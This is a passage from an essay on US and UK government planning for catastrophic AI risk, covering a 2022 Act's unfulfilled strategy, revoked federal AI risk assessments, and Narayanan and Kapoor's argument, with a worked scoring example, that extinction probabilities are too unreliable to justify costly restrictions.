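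They doubted that numerical estimates from experts would help with a risk so new, and thought that ranking risks as different as volcanoes and AI by probability would hide more than it revealed. For each risk, they described how a disaster might unfold and where people could intervene. Their options for AI included requiring human oversight of high-risk decisions, preserving the ability to roll back systems, and pausing development until safety protocols exist.

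Under response and recovery, however, the researchers wrote that AI was "not applicable" because the possible paths to disaster were too uncertain. Response and recovery are FEMA's main work and the focus of the Act's strategy. The judgement also seems mistaken, because planners can prepare for a disaster's effects without knowing its cause. For nuclear war, the researchers suggested stockpiling food and medical supplies, which would be just as useful if an AI system had brought down the power grid.

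Willis and colleagues recommended that governments develop plans and strategies when an assessment rests on "adequate evidence", and they said the evidence on AI falls well short of that. They also advised adapting plans to uncertainty that no research can remove, so they weren't telling governments to wait for proof. But an official who preferred to do nothing about AI could cite the first recommendation as support.

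### Did the planning follow?

No strategy of the kind the Act requires has become public. FEMA publishes additions to the same plans, such as its *Federal Evacuation Support Annex* (2025), so secrecy isn't an obvious explanation. Access to a document about the collapse of government might still be restricted, however.

A national exercise that began in April 2026, in which a terrorist group uses cyber attacks to damage critical infrastructure, does not appear to be a result of the Act. FEMA alternates between natural disasters and attacks every two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises*, and the 2024 exercise featured a hurricane in Hawaii, so an attack was already due in 2026. The same overview, updated in July 2026, traces the legal basis of the exercises back to 1988 without mentioning the 2022 Act. FEMA doesn't publish the results, so Congress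 may know more than the public about what officials learned.

The change of president doesn't fully explain the lack of a strategy. Joe Biden's administration had already had two years to write one, and didn't need to wait for RAND's assessment. Donald Trump took office less than three months after the assessment appeared, and on his fourth day he called for FEMA to be dissolved in its current form, as the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026) recounts. An agency that may be dissolved has little reason to start a difficult task with no deadline.

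The change of president more clearly affected another set of assessments. In October 2023 Biden ordered federal agencies to assess each year how AI could endanger the infrastructure they oversee, such as power and water. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the first 17 assessments. None measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be, so no agency could fully match its precautions to the risks. Agencies told GAO that they had had only 90 days, and the guidance from the Department of Homeland Security was incomplete. The next round was due in January 2025, and Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January, his first day in office.

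Trump could end the annual assessments without Congress because they rested on an executive order. The duties in the 2022 Act survived because only Congress can repeal it, but the Act sets no deadline for the strategy, so they have had little practical effect under either president. The next report to Congress isn't due until December 2033. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI is mid-2029, so if he is right, it will arrive more than four years before the government has to look at the risk again. The American security think tank CNAS (2025) argued that risk assessment and preparedness were still needed even though the Trump administration preferred innovation to restrictive regulation.

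### Can a probability justify a policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments are right not to base policy on a probability of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject. Unlike a private company, which can act on a hunch, a government that bans people from releasing their models openly owes them an explanation. An expert estimate of 10% provides one only if the experts can justify the number.

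Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but there has never been an AI catastrophe, and animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are almost no guide to whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a large one, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median among people with a strong forecasting record was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the skilled forecasters gave a figure close to zero.

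A good record on other questions doesn't reveal whom to trust about rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One reports it exactly. The other never goes below 1%, so a one-in-a-million danger becomes 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 1% of the forecasts differ, and on those the better forecaster's advantage under a common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, is itself only about 0.01. The average advantage is therefore roughly

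0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

An advantage of 0.0001 is hard to detect because luck makes individual scores vary far more, with a variance of about 0.1. After N forecasts, the standard error of the average is √(0.1/N). It takes 100 million forecasts to bring that down to about 0.00003, which is small enough to detect the advantage. No human forecaster will make that many, so someone who exaggerates tiny risks ten-thousandfold could keep an excellent record for life.

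Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. The same scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, which gives forecasters another reason to err upwards. They acknowledge that forecasters also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside because the people calling for restrictions relied on high estimates.

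A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" existential risk, which is also a claim about probabilities, and nobody has a track record of predicting that either. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

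The reply has merit because doing nothing is also a decision. By the rule from the first section, a government that rejects a precaution is acting as though p were below C/L, even if it never states a number. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £10 trillion (the costs here are invented). If preventing it costs £10 billion, C/L is 0.1%, and both medians from the tournament are high enough to justify the expense. If prevention costs £200 billion, C/L is 2%, and the AI experts' median is high enough but the skilled forecasters' is not, so their disagreement matters only in this case.

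Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the true risk may be one in a million, which the tournament doesn't rule out and which wouldn't justify even the cheap precaution. Their argument is much stronger against costly restrictions that depend on a particular risk estimate, such as a ban on training larger models, than against cheap preparations. They favour policies that work across a range of estimates.

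Another reader raised a problem that better data wouldn't solve. An asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth if nobody intervenes is a clear quantity, but it isn't clear what "the risk if nobody does anything" would mean for AI, because companies make their products more controllable in the ordinary course of business.

### Acting on a forecast and ignoring one

A government can ignore its own forecast more easily than act on it. British ministers would need Parliament to pass a law before they could ban a type of model outright, and American agencies need authority from Congress, which the 2022 Act didn't provide. Courts can also strike down an agency's rule if the agency can't give a reasoned explanation for it. An agency that banned a model because of a 10% estimate would have to defend that estimate, which it usually wouldn't have to do if it only published it.

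Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this imbalance, since they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict others. They prefer forecasts of measurable milestones, such as benchmark scores, because people can check them and learn which forecasters are reliable. Parliament could use AISI's measurements as milestones, for instance by requiring extra security from any developer whose model completes eight-hour hacking tasks 80% of the time. It would have to let AISI keep replacing the tasks, since Mythos Preview has already completed all the longest ones.

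However, the burden of proof doesn't explain the missing American strategy. Planning how to feed people after a disaster doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, and Congress has already ordered that planning without first requiring a probability estimate.
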